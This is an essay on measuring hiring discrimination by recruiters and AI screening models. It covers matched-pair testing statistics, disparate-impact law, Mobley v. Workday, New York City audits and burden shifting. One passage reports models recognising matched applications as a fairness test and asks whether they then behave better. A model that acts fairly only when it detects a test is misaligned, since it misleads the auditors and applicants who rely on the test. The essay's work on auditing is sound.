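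The salary gap reflects wording as well as gender, because the male versions also described the applicant in words like "decisive" and the female ones in words like "empathetic". In a smaller experiment, Keita and colleagues separated the effects of gender and wording. Where the name, title and pronouns had a clear effect of their own, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap.

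### How many pairs it takes

Investigators who send fictitious applications to human employers rarely get past the first callback. With a model, they can test every stage it handles, because it will estimate a salary, rank a shortlist or write a recommendation for an applicant who doesn't exist. They can also give the same model thousands of matched pairs of applications. A recruiter would remember the first version of a résumé when he saw the second, but a model normally has no memory of earlier requests. Investigators can therefore test an individual decision, which matters because, as Kleinberg and colleagues observe, a statistical gap doesn't by itself establish disparate treatment in any particular case. An applicant who thinks the model rejected her because of her race could ask for her application to be run again under another name.

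The largest advantage is in measuring small effects. Suppose an investigator scores each pair +1 if the model invites only the white applicant, −1 if it invites only the Black applicant and 0 if it treats them alike. The average score is the gap, *g*. If the model treats the two applicants differently in a share *d* of the pairs, the variance of a score is *d* − *g*², which is very close to *d* when the gap is small. The average over *n* pairs therefore has a standard error of about √(*d*/*n*). To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the investigator needs the gap to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 plus 0.84). Solving for *n* gives

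*n* ≈ 7.85 × *d* / *g*².

In Gao and colleagues' data, *d* ranged from 2.3 percent for one model to 15.2 percent for another. To detect a gap of one percentage point (*g* = 0.01), the investigator would need between about 1,800 and 11,900 pairs. Detecting the same gap in a recruiter who invites about a quarter of applicants would take about 29,000 applications from each group. The matched-input test needs far fewer because the two versions of each application differ only in the name, so most of the variation between applicants cancels out.

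Detecting a gap of a tenth of a point takes a hundred times as many pairs as detecting a gap of one point, or between about 180,000 and 1.2 million. Even that is feasible, since Keita and colleagues designed their study around nearly 1.5 million requests. But more requests don't make up for a narrow sample. Vohra and Ravikiran sent more than 40,000 requests but used only twelve basic profiles for each kind of decision, and a model might behave differently on other profiles.

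To certify a model, the investigator has to show that its gap is smaller than some limit. If the model is even-handed, showing that its gap is below one point in either direction takes only about 9 percent more pairs than detecting a one-point gap at the same error rates. It is harder to decide whether one point is small enough. At that gap, a recruiter who reads 500 applications a year from one group would wrongly turn away five people, while a vendor's model that reads a million would wrongly turn away 10,000.

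### What a clean result leaves open

A result that shows no gap applies only to the prompt tested. Gao and colleagues gave models a bare description of the job and the applicant and asked for a one-word reply. Vohra and Ravikiran also kept their prompts minimal, and both teams turned off the models' reasoning wherever they could. Karvonen and Marks found gaps that appeared or disappeared depending on whether the prompt included a company description or a request for reasoning, so the company with twenty recruiters should test the model with its own prompt, job descriptions and settings.

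Vohra and Ravikiran also found that, in rankings, being listed first helped an applicant at least as much as any demographic difference they measured, although the margin of error was wide. Rewording the instructions at first appeared to produce a penalty of 0.32 rating points against Black names. They then discovered that their schedule had paired Black names with weaker applications more often, and the penalty vanished when they corrected for this. Because they were testing a model, they could simply reassign the names, whereas a similar error in a study of human employers might have wasted a year of fieldwork.

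They also checked whether the models recognised the test. When four copies of one application appeared side by side under different names, the models described the request as a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time, and they always ranked the copies equally. The models may have done so because the applications were otherwise identical, rather than to appear fair, since they also tied every set of copies that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When an application appeared alone, none of the models mentioned a fairness test unprompted. Sending the two versions in separate requests is therefore an easy way to disguise the test, though a model may detect more than it writes about.

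Morla, Bellibaltu and colleagues (2026) caution in *AgentFairBench*, a matched-name test for AI agents, that names mix race with social class here too. Models may also fail to infer race from a name. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), GPT-5.2 identified a user as Black 99.3 percent of the time when the prompt stated it, but only 8.6 to 35.6 percent when a name was the only clue. If changing the name has no effect, the model may be ignoring race, or it may not have inferred it from the name.

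Removing names creates the opposite problem. If the vendor's software deletes the name before the model reads the application, changing the name can't affect the result, and the system will pass. But Gaebler and colleagues found that a simple statistical classifier could still predict race and sex quite accurately from applications with names, pronouns and other obvious clues removed. A model could do the same and penalise applicants for the race or sex it inferred. To catch this, an investigator has to vary subtler clues too, such as colleges and clubs, but some of these are also legitimate qualifications.

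Updates can also change a model's bias. Gao and colleagues found that OpenAI's models went from favouring white names by 2.12 points, to favouring Black names by 0.61, to showing no clear gap, so a finding about any one of them would have been wrong about the next. Recruiters change too, but a company would notice if all twenty were replaced overnight, while it might not notice a vendor switching the model behind a product. A certificate therefore has to name the model version and settings it covers. Kleinberg and colleagues note that systems that retrain continually may have no stored version to go back to.

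Above all, the investigator has to know which fact to change. Discrimination law lists the protected traits, but there is no list of the ways a vendor might profit. If the company already suspects that the model favours subscribers to the vendor's coaching, it can add the subscription to some applications, remove it from others and count the pairs as before. If it has no particular suspicion, it could vary each fact in turn, which would take 50 tests for an application with 50 facts. Finding a preference that appears only when two facts occur together would take 1,225 tests, or about 15 million pairs at 11,900 pairs per test. Those tests would still miss a preference triggered by something outside the application, such as the date or the name of the employer.

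## Outcome statistics for human decisions and for screening software

An investigator who doesn't know which fact to change can start instead from decisions that people or models have already made about real applicants. If one group was selected at a much lower rate than others, something in the process probably disadvantaged its members. The investigator doesn't have to invent applicants, and the results can't be distorted by an employer or model detecting a test and behaving better during it. But real applicants, unlike matched pairs, differ in experience, schooling and much else, so a gap in selection rates may have nothing to do with race.

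### Comparing selection rates

In 1978, four American enforcement agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which include a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of disparate impact if it is below 80 percent of the highest rate for any group. An employer that hires 12 percent of its white applicants and 9 percent of its Black applicants fails, because 9 is 75 percent of 12.

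This rule does not account for chance. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about grand juries in Hidalgo County, Texas, the U.S. Supreme Court used a test that does. Mexican Americans made up 79 percent of the county's population but 339 of the 870 people summoned over eleven years. A random draw would have produced about 688, with a standard deviation of about 12, so the actual number was about 29 standard deviations below that. The Court said that in large samples, a gap of more than two or three standard deviations would make a social scientist doubt that the draw was random.

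The same calculation works for hiring. Suppose 30 percent of the qualified applicants belong to a minority and the employer hires 100 people. If group membership makes no difference, about 30 of them should come from the minority, with

standard deviation = √(100 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 4.6.

If only 19 do, the shortfall of 11 is 2.4 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce 19 or fewer slightly less than 1 percent of the time. The probability that the employer discriminated also depends on how common discrimination was to begin with and on whether 30 percent is the right figure for the pool, so it isn't necessarily 99 percent.

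In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the statistical evidence of discrimination depended on which pool of qualified teachers the district's hiring was compared with. The district, outside St. Louis, had hired 405 teachers in two years, and 15 of them were Black. If the pool included the city, 15.4 percent of qualified teachers were Black and the district should have hired about 62, a gap of more than six standard deviations. If the pool excluded the city, 5.7 percent were Black and the expected number was about 23, a gap of less than two standard deviations. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the trial court to decide which pool was right.

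In *Teamsters v. United States*, decided the same year, the disparity was too large to raise such doubts. Eight of a trucking company's 1,828 long-distance drivers were Black. The government also presented more than 40 specific instances of discrimination, and the Court accepted the statistics and the instances together as proof that the company routinely and intentionally discriminated.

The four-fifths rule and the standard-deviation test can disagree, as they do in two of these three cases, all with a pool that is 30 percent minority:

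| People hired | Minority hires expected | Minority hires made | Standard deviations short | Minority rate as a share of the majority's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 0.7 | 58% |
| 100 | 30 | 19 | 2.4 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 2,850 | 3.3 | 93% |

The first employer fails the four-fifths rule because of one person. The third passes easily, though its shortfall is hard to explain by chance. The guidelines allow for both cases by letting agencies disregard large differences based on small numbers and pursue small differences that matter in practice.

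With screening software, almost every case moves towards the bottom row. Suppose a vendor's model has screened a million applications, 300,000 of them from the minority, and advanced 20 percent of the majority and 19.8 percent of the minority. The gap is about 2.3 standard deviations, although the minority's rate is 99 percent of the majority's. With that much data, almost any difference between groups will be statistically significant, so it is more useful to ask how large the difference is and what caused it.

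### Strong statistics, one defendant

In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Supreme Court considered a much better study than most employment plaintiffs can afford, but the study didn't help Warren McCleskey, who relied on it. McCleskey, who was Black, was sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a white police officer during a robbery. David Baldus and two colleagues examined more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases from the 1970s. They found that, after accounting for 39 other factors, defendants whose victims were white were 4.3 times as likely to receive a death sentence as those whose victims were Black.

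By five votes to four, the Court assumed that the study was valid and upheld the sentence. McCleskey had to prove that the decision makers in his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose, and the majority thought that statistics about the whole state could not prove this. It distinguished employment cases partly because an employer is a single body that can be asked to explain its numbers, whereas each of Georgia's juries was different and had heard different evidence. Justice Brennan answered in dissent that, on Baldus's figures, more than half of the defendants sentenced to death for killing white people would not have been if their victims had been Black. (Whether a bare probability of that kind should ever count as proof is an old argument in the theory of evidence.)

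The majority's reasoning fits the twenty recruiters fairly well, because company-wide figures average over all of them and an applicant can't tell whether the one who read her application contributed to the gap. The reasoning fits a screening model much less well, because one model with fixed settings screens every application, so its overall record is the record of the decision maker in her case. A matched-input test is still needed to identify which applicants would have got through without the bias.

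### Comparing how the selected people perform

Selection rates don't show whether the groups were equally qualified. The economist Gary Becker suggested a way around this problem, called an outcome test. If an employer dislikes a group, its members will have to be unusually good to get hired, so those who are hired should outperform the other hires. An investigator can therefore ignore the applicants' qualifications and compare how the selected members of each group later perform.

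Becker's notion of discrimination was broader than the legal notion of motive. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that it covered an employer that passes over good minority workers because it doesn't know how good they are. The employer only has to act as if it had a preference and give up profit as a result, so the idea is easy to apply to a model.

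Becker's reasoning concerns applicants who were barely accepted, but the usual test averages over everyone who was accepted. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this the problem of infra-marginality. Suppose an employer hires everyone who has at least a 50 percent chance of succeeding in the job. In group A, 100 of the people hired have a 90 percent chance and 100 have a 60 percent chance. In group B, 50 have a 90 percent chance and 150 have a 60 percent chance. The average success rate is 75 percent for group A and 67.5 percent for group B. An outcome test suggests that the employer held group B to a lower standard, even though both groups faced the same 50 percent threshold.

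The test can also miss real discrimination. Suppose group A is as before, but the employer now requires at least a 70 percent chance of success from group B. It hires 50 members of group B with a 90 percent chance and 150 with a 70 percent chance. It rejects 100 with a 60 percent chance, whom it would have hired if they had belonged to group A. The average success rate of those hired is 75 percent in both groups, so the employer passes the test.

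Camelia Simoiu published a repair called the threshold test with Corbett-Davies and Goel in 2017. It estimates the bar for searching a driver directly, rather than comparing averages. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest police departments in North Carolina. For each racial group in each department, they knew how often officers searched drivers and how often a search turned up contraband. Lowering the bar leads to more searches, but a smaller share of them turn up contraband. If a group carries contraband more often, officers search its members more often and a larger share of those searches succeed, even if the bar stays the same. If one assumes a general shape for how risk varies among drivers, one can infer a good deal about where the bar is from the two rates together.

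Each group supplies only two rates, which are not enough to determine three unknowns: the bar for a search, the average risk and the spread of risk. The researchers therefore assumed that patterns of risk were related across departments and estimated all the departments together. Officers appeared to search white drivers when the chance of finding something reached roughly 15 percent, but Black and Hispanic drivers when it reached roughly half that or less. As with Neumark's correction for matched résumés, the reliability of the result depends on assumptions about a quantity that nobody observed.

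*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull, 2022) uses a second correction. A judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether he would have come back to court, so outcomes exist only for people who were released. But New York City assigns cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges release many more people than others. The more defendants a judge releases, the closer the misconduct rate among those released comes to the rate for all defendants. The researchers extended that trend, separately for white and Black defendants, to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. They could then compare release rates for white and Black defendants who would have behaved the same way if released, and about two thirds of the racial gap remained.

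Arnold, Dobbie and Hull also applied their method to a machine-learning model that predicted misconduct without using race. They found that it would recommend release for white defendants about 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Neither result establishes a motive, because a defendant's future behavior has to be estimated, and even an estimate made in good faith from past records can produce such a gap. A further analysis of the bail judges found signs of both racial bias and the use of race as a statistical predictor of misconduct.

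An employer that replaces its recruiters with one model loses the variation between decision makers that made the bail study possible. The employer could make up for some of this loss by letting through a small random share of the applicants the model rejects and seeing how they do. Few managers would have tolerated this as a way of checking on a recruiter.

Even a perfect outcome test would miss some discrimination. An employer who rates women lower because of accurate statistics loses no profit, so the test doesn't detect the discrimination, although Title VII forbids it. The measure of success may be biased, as when the police arrest one group more readily for the same minor offence. A decision maker can also discriminate by choosing to ignore relevant information. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores borrowers only by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history.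 If white and minority borrowers in the same neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are accurate for both groups, yet the bank turns away creditworthy people in the poorer, mostly minority neighbourhoods.

### Is a disparity a wrong, or only evidence of one?

All of these methods measure effects, and American officials now disagree sharply about how much legal weight an effect should carry. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court treated an unjustified disparity as unlawful even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Duke Power required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test for certain jobs. Neither requirement had much to do with job performance, and both excluded Black workers more often than white workers.

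In April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and other federal agencies to give disparate-impact claims low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). In the order, he objected to a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups fare differently, a phrase the Justice Department quoted in June 2026. On June 4, 2026, the head of the EEOC signed a plan for the agency to file no disparate-impact lawsuits, according to The Employer Handbook's *The DOJ Called the EEOC’s Disparate-Impact Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026).

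The constitutional argument followed five days later, in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The Office reasons that nearly every hiring practice affects some group more than another, so an employer who is liable for unequal outcomes will be tempted to even them out by choosing people by race. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated by race in doing so.

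To remove the temptation, the Office of Legal Counsel would limit liability in three ways. First, an employer could justify a practice by showing that it is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose, and tests of aptitude or knowledge would count as job-related unless shown otherwise. Second, the plaintiff would have to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity. Third, the plaintiff would have to identify an alternative that works equally well, costs no more and produces less disparity. An employer who refuses such an alternative has no obvious innocent reason for doing so, so the Office thinks the refusal supports an inference of intent. The Office would still allow statistics as evidence of intent, citing *Teamsters*.

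The New Haven case gives the Office's worry about quotas some basis, but the Office's reading of the statute is harder to accept. The 1991 amendments require an employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is "consistent with business necessity", and the Office takes "necessity" to include whatever is convenient or helpful. It argues that only this reading keeps Title VII constitutional, and relies heavily on recent Supreme Court decisions about voting rights. The Employer Handbook calls that reasoning untested when extended to employment.

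The motive-only view treats a disparity as important only because it may reveal somebody's intent. It therefore has the odd consequence that a disparity a model learned from its training data, which nobody wanted or noticed, would not matter legally. *Griggs* would cover such a disparity, but the Office's version of disparate impact might not. Plaintiffs may, however, find the third requirement easier to meet against a model than against a company's recruiters, because a vendor can train or adjust many versions of a model and compare them, as Karvonen and Marks did when they edited race out of several models' internal activity. But their edits slightly lowered the models' general knowledge scores, and the Office would side with the employer wherever the alternative's effectiveness is open to reasonable debate.

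Neither the order nor the opinion changes what a private plaintiff may sue for. The opinion binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. The Office expressly leaves age discrimination aside because courts don't treat age, unlike race, as a constitutionally suspect category. States can enforce their own laws, and some are adding to them. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026). Private plaintiffs do lose the help of a federal agency that can investigate and sue on their behalf. Lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) expect the opinion to lay the groundwork for asking the Supreme Court to reconsider *Griggs*. A ruling against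 *Griggs* on constitutional grounds would affect private claims and quite possibly state ones.

On October 19, 2026, the Supreme Court accepted a case that raises the converse question of whether someone can prove intent without a disparity. Montgomery County, Maryland, changed how it admits students to four selective middle schools, partly by considering poverty at the schools applicants came from. The share of Asian American students then fell. ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026) reports that a group of parents sued, claiming the county had designed the policy to produce this result. The lower courts dismissed the suit because Asian American students still made up a larger share of those admitted than of those who applied.

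The dispute is again over which comparison to use. Asian American students did well relative to the applicant pool but lost places relative to the earlier policy. The parents argue that the first comparison would let a government set a racial target and hit it without ever having to answer questions about its purpose. The county calls its policy a colourblind lottery. *Feeney* seems to support letting the parents' case proceed, since a government can intend to reduce a group's share whatever that share was. The parents would still have to prove that the county acted because of the effect and not in spite of it.

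The case concerns the Constitution's limits on government, so a ruling won't directly change private employers' duties under Title VII or state law. But it could influence how judges in employment cases weigh statistics as evidence of intent, and Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* notes that it may affect disparate impact in employment. The case is also a reminder to companies seeking a certificate that a model may select a group at an adequate rate and still treat its members worse than it otherwise would.

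### New York City's published audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has prohibited employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The auditor compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, dividing each group's rate by that of the most selected group. If the tool gives scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

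These are the ratios used in the four-fifths rule, but the law sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although a plaintiff could cite the figure in court. The audit doesn't cover age or disability. It also wouldn't show whether the tool favors applicants who bought coaching from the vendor, since they could be of any race or sex.

Few employers have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. They could not determine how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its tool does. An employer with a poor ratio has a reason to decide that it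 doesn't, so the published audits probably overrepresent employers with good ratios.

Enforcement has been weak. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to Mills, but the city's consumer protection department relied mainly on complaints, and applicants rarely know that software screened them. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. In an audit published in December 2025, the state comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

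### *Mobley v. Workday*

The largest American lawsuit over screening software shows how hard it can be for outsiders to get the statistics at all. Workday sells recruiting software through which people submitted more than 356 million applications in 2024, according to the Columbus' BIN 1230 report *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its software and every employer rejected him, sometimes within hours. He argues that his résumé could have indicated his race because it lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college.

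Workday is not the employer, so the court first had to decide whether anyone could sue it. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday was not an employment agency but might be an agent of its customers, because they had plausibly handed it their traditional task of rejecting and advancing candidates (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024) quotes the company's website on "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". According to Strydom's *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings* (2026), the court has since said that this liability covers what Workday's own AI does, but not screening by criteria an employer chose.

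Columbus' BIN 1230 reports that Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended its tools to discriminate, but let the disparate impact claim continue. The court considered only Mobley's allegations when it rejected the intent claim, so nobody has tested that claim against evidence. Its failure is unsurprising after *Feeney*, because even if Workday knew of a disparity, Mobley would have had to allege facts suggesting that the company wanted it. Only the disparate impact claim addresses whether the software itself systematically disfavours Black applicants. If courts adopted the Office of Legal Counsel's view, the plaintiffs would have to use their statistics to prove an intent that they have already failed to allege convincingly.

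On June 22, 2026, Lin allowed claims under California law to proceed, even for applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in employment. On July 6 she refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The Justice Department's opinion does not cover the age and California claims, so much of the lawsuit could survive even if courts accepted the opinion.

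The plaintiffs asked in September to represent nationwide classes of applicants. In its reply, filed on November 10, Workday argues largely that evidence is missing. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), more than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, but Workday says that for the overwhelming majority there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained didn't include it, and gave no opinion on what caused the disparities. Workday also argues that applicants describe the same rejection or silence at the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and at nearly 500 that had not.

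That last argument is weaker than it looks, because most applicants are rejected or hear nothing, whichever employer they apply to. The plaintiffs count about 27 million job offers in 2024, or one for every thirteen applications. Comparing the selection rates of different groups before and after an employer switched the feature on would be more informative. Lin will hear both sides on March 9, 2027.

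### What logs make possible, and who has them

Personnel files cover the people who were hired and contain little or nothing about those who weren't, which is why the Supreme Court in *Hazelwood* had to argue about census figures. A screening system can log every application, with the time, the model version, the employer's settings, the score and what the recruiter did next. An investigator with those logs can count the actual applicants. She can also separate the model's contribution from the recruiter's, for example by checking whether a gap between groups is already present in the scores or appears only when recruiters choose among high-scoring applicants.

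Logs also solve much of the problem with Becker's test. Researchers had to infer the threshold at which police officers searched drivers. If a model advances everyone who scores above 70, the threshold is in its settings, and an investigator can limit the comparison to applicants who scored just above it. If those from group B do clearly better in the job than those from group A, the model has been underrating group B.

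The vendor usually stores these logs, because the software runs on its systems and serves many employers, but storing them does not give it a legal right to them. On May 29, 2026, a magistrate judge refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no right to demand that data from them. CDF Labor Law (2026) cites the contract, under which each customer owns its content. The plaintiffs can instead subpoena employers one by one. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, report that some subpoenaed employers told the plaintiffs to ask Workday.

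The same order held that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's own bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data for them and used the results to give legal advice. The company did not lose that privilege by mentioning the tests in a public fact sheet. Maatman and colleagues, who advise employers, recommend arranging bias tests this way. A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise that it tests for bias while withholding the results.

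Logs often lack a fact that the comparison requires. Workday's lacked age, and many systems keep race and sex separate from the application so that the model can't use them. For the coaching subscription, the missing fact is who subscribed, which the vendor's customer list would show. With that list and the logs, the company could run an outcome test for a commercial preference. If the model gives subscribers a bonus, those who score just above the bar should do worse in the job than non-subscribers with the same score. The company would need the job records of about 1,500 subscribers and 1,500 non-subscribers who scored near the bar to have an 80 percent chance of telling a 60 percent success rate from a 65 percent one, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. An employer that hires a few hundred people a year would take many years to collect these records, so it would need to pool them with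 records from other employers that use the vendor's software.

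## Burden shifting and the reasons people give

Employers controlled most of the evidence about hiring decisions long before there were logs to subpoena. An applicant rejected by one of the twenty recruiters usually knows little beyond her own qualifications and the result. Justice Powell, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court in *McDonnell Douglas Corporation v. Green* (1973), set out three steps that let someone in her position bring a case even when nobody admits to a prohibited motive.

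First, the applicant shows that she belongs to a protected group, she was qualified for the job, the company rejected her, and it kept looking for people with similar qualifications. Second, the company has to state a legitimate reason for rejecting her, perhaps that she had never used payroll software. Third, she can try to prove that this reason was a pretext, meaning it was not the real one.

McDonnell Douglas laid off Percy Green, a Black mechanic, who then joined a protest in which drivers blocked the roads to the company's plant with their cars. When he applied for a mechanic's job the next year, the company turned him down and cited the protest. The Court accepted this as a legitimate reason but sent the case back so that Green could try to show it was a pretext. The most useful evidence would have been that the company kept or rehired white workers who had done something equally serious.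 The company's earlier treatment of Green and its general policy towards minority employees could also count, but Green eventually lost the case.

### The burden that never moves

In burden shifting, only the duty to produce evidence passes to the employer. In *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), the Court said that the burden of persuasion "remains at all times with the plaintiff". It described the first step, the applicant's initial showing, as "not onerous". That step only rules out the most common innocent explanations, such as the applicant being unqualified or the job not being open. The second step, in which the employer gives its reason, is also easy to meet because the employer doesn't have to convince anyone that the reason is true. But if the employer gives no reason and the court believes the applicant's evidence from the first step, the applicant wins.

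Judges disagreed for years about what should happen when an employer gives a reason for its decision and the plaintiff disproves it. Melvin Hicks, a Black shift commander at a Missouri halfway house, lost his job after his superiors accused him of breaking rules. The trial judge found that this was not the real reason, since they had overlooked equally bad or worse conduct by his colleagues. The judge still ruled against Hicks, because the superiors might have been pursuing a personal grudge. The United States and the EEOC argued in their *St. Mary's Honor Center v Hicks Brief Amici Curiae* that a plaintiff who discredits every stated reason is entitled to win. The Supreme Court rejected that view five to four in *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), holding that a jury that disbelieves the employer may infer discrimination but doesn't have to.

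*Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000) confirmed the other half of that rule. The company fired Roger Reeves, a 57-year-old factory supervisor, supposedly for keeping poor attendance records. He presented evidence that the records were accurate, and a jury found that the company had fired him for his age. An appeals court threw out the verdict for lack of further proof. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that the first showing and a disproved reason can be enough for a jury to find discrimination.

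### Why a false reason is evidence

In *Furnco Construction Corp. v. Waters* (1978), the Court explained the three steps by reasoning that employers generally act for some reason, so once the legitimate reasons have been eliminated, a prohibited one is more likely than not. The method also relies on the employer knowing its own reasons. The employer has to commit to one, which the applicant can then check against documents and the treatment of other people.

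The strength of the inference depends on how often innocent employers give false reasons. Suppose that after the first step the chance that ethnicity played a part in the rejection is 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that 90 percent of employers with a prohibited motive would give a false reason, compared with 15 percent of employers without one. Proof that the reason is false then has a likelihood ratio of 6 and raises the odds to 6 to 4, a probability of 60 percent, which satisfies the preponderance standard. But innocent employers may also lie to spare an applicant's feelings or to hide that they gave the job to a friend. If 30 percent of them would give a false reason, the ratio is only 3 and the probability about 43 percent, so the applicant loses. The rule in *Hicks* makes sense on this view, because a jury has to judge how likely an innocent lie is in the case before it.

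### Striking jurors

The Supreme Court adapted the three steps to jury selection in *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986). American lawyers can use peremptory strikes to remove a limited number of potential jurors without giving a reason. At James Batson's trial for burglary, the prosecutor used his strikes to remove all four Black people in the pool. The Court held that a defendant can object to strikes that appear to be based on race. The prosecutor must then give a neutral reason for each one, and the judge decides whether race was the real reason.

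Neutral reasons for striking a juror are easy to find. In *Purkett v. Elem* (1995), a prosecutor said he had struck two Black men because of their long hair and facial hair, and the Court held that a reason need not even be plausible at the second step. Objections mostly succeed where the record allows a comparison between the people struck and the people seated. Over six trials of Curtis Flowers in Mississippi, the state struck 41 of 42 Black potential jurors. At the sixth trial, prosecutors asked the five Black people they struck a total of 145 questions and asked the eleven seated white jurors a total of 12. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019).

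Justice Thurgood Marshall had predicted in *Batson* that the procedure would not end discrimination, because prosecutors could easily invent neutral reasons and could also deceive themselves. Unconscious racism might lead a prosecutor to see a Black juror as "sullen" when he would not have thought that of a white juror who acted the same way.

### When people don't know their own reasons

Psychologists had already collected evidence for Marshall's second worry. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings chose the pair on the far right 40 percent of the time and the pair on the far left 12 percent. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everybody denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their judgements and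 give whatever explanation seems plausible.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran an experiment that is closer to recruiting. Students read the file of a woman applying for a job at a crisis centre and rated her on several qualities. The researchers varied facts such as her looks and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview. The students described the influences on their ratings of her intelligence quite accurately. For her other qualities, such as how likeable she was, their accounts bore little relation to what had influenced their ratings, but did resemble the guesses of people who had never seen the file.

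In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Participants noticed about a quarter of the swaps. The rest of the time they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by praising a feature that only the wrong face had.

Samuel Sommers and Michael Norton applied the idea to *Batson* in 2007. They asked students and practising lawyers to act as the prosecutor of a Black defendant and strike one of two potential jurors, one Black and one white. They swapped the jurors' races between participants to balance out the jurors' other characteristics. Participants struck the Black juror 63 percent of the time, but few cited race as a reason.

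Critics have found weaknesses in the older experiments. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that position may have affected the shoppers only indirectly. If the shoppers examined the stockings one after another and slightly preferred the latest pair, those who cited quality could have been honestly describing the comparison they made. People are also better at reporting rules they applied deliberately. For example, a recruiter who rejects everyone without a driving licence can presumably state that rule.

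Even so, the research weakens the third step in two ways. First, a recruiter who sincerely believes a mistaken explanation makes a convincing witness, and many courts ask only whether the employer honestly believed its stated reason. Second, people also invent reasons when they have no prohibited motive, so a false reason is weaker evidence of discrimination, as in the calculation with 30 percent. Comparisons between applicants are more reliable because they don't depend on how well the recruiter understands his own reasons. Washington State went further for jury selection in 2018. Its judges must disallow a strike if an informed observer could view race as a factor, even without proof of intent.

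### The campaign to overrule the framework

Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch object to the three steps on legal grounds. In a dissent quoted in Employment Law Worldview's *Rethinking Summary Judgment in Employment Discrimination Litigation*, Thomas wrote that the Court made them up "out of whole cloth". Title VII forbids an employer to act because of a protected trait, and it doesn't mention pretext. Courts have also moved the steps from trials to summary judgment, where a judge can end a case before trial if no important fact is really in dispute. A plaintiff at that stage should only have to show that a reasonable jury could find for her, but the critics say some judges make her disprove the employer's reason.

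Julio Licinio's case shows how this can happen. He was dean of a public medical school in New York until the interim president demoted him in 2019 and cut his salary by more than half. A month earlier, he had complained that the school cut his wife's pay but not the pay of white male professors. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, his lawyers, Thompson and Roper, stress that he had no negative reviews and that a human resources official testified that his complaints "could have been part of" the reason. The school cited unprofessional conduct and wasteful spending. The appeals court held that Licinio hadn't produced enough evidence that these reasons were a pretext, so no jury heard the case.

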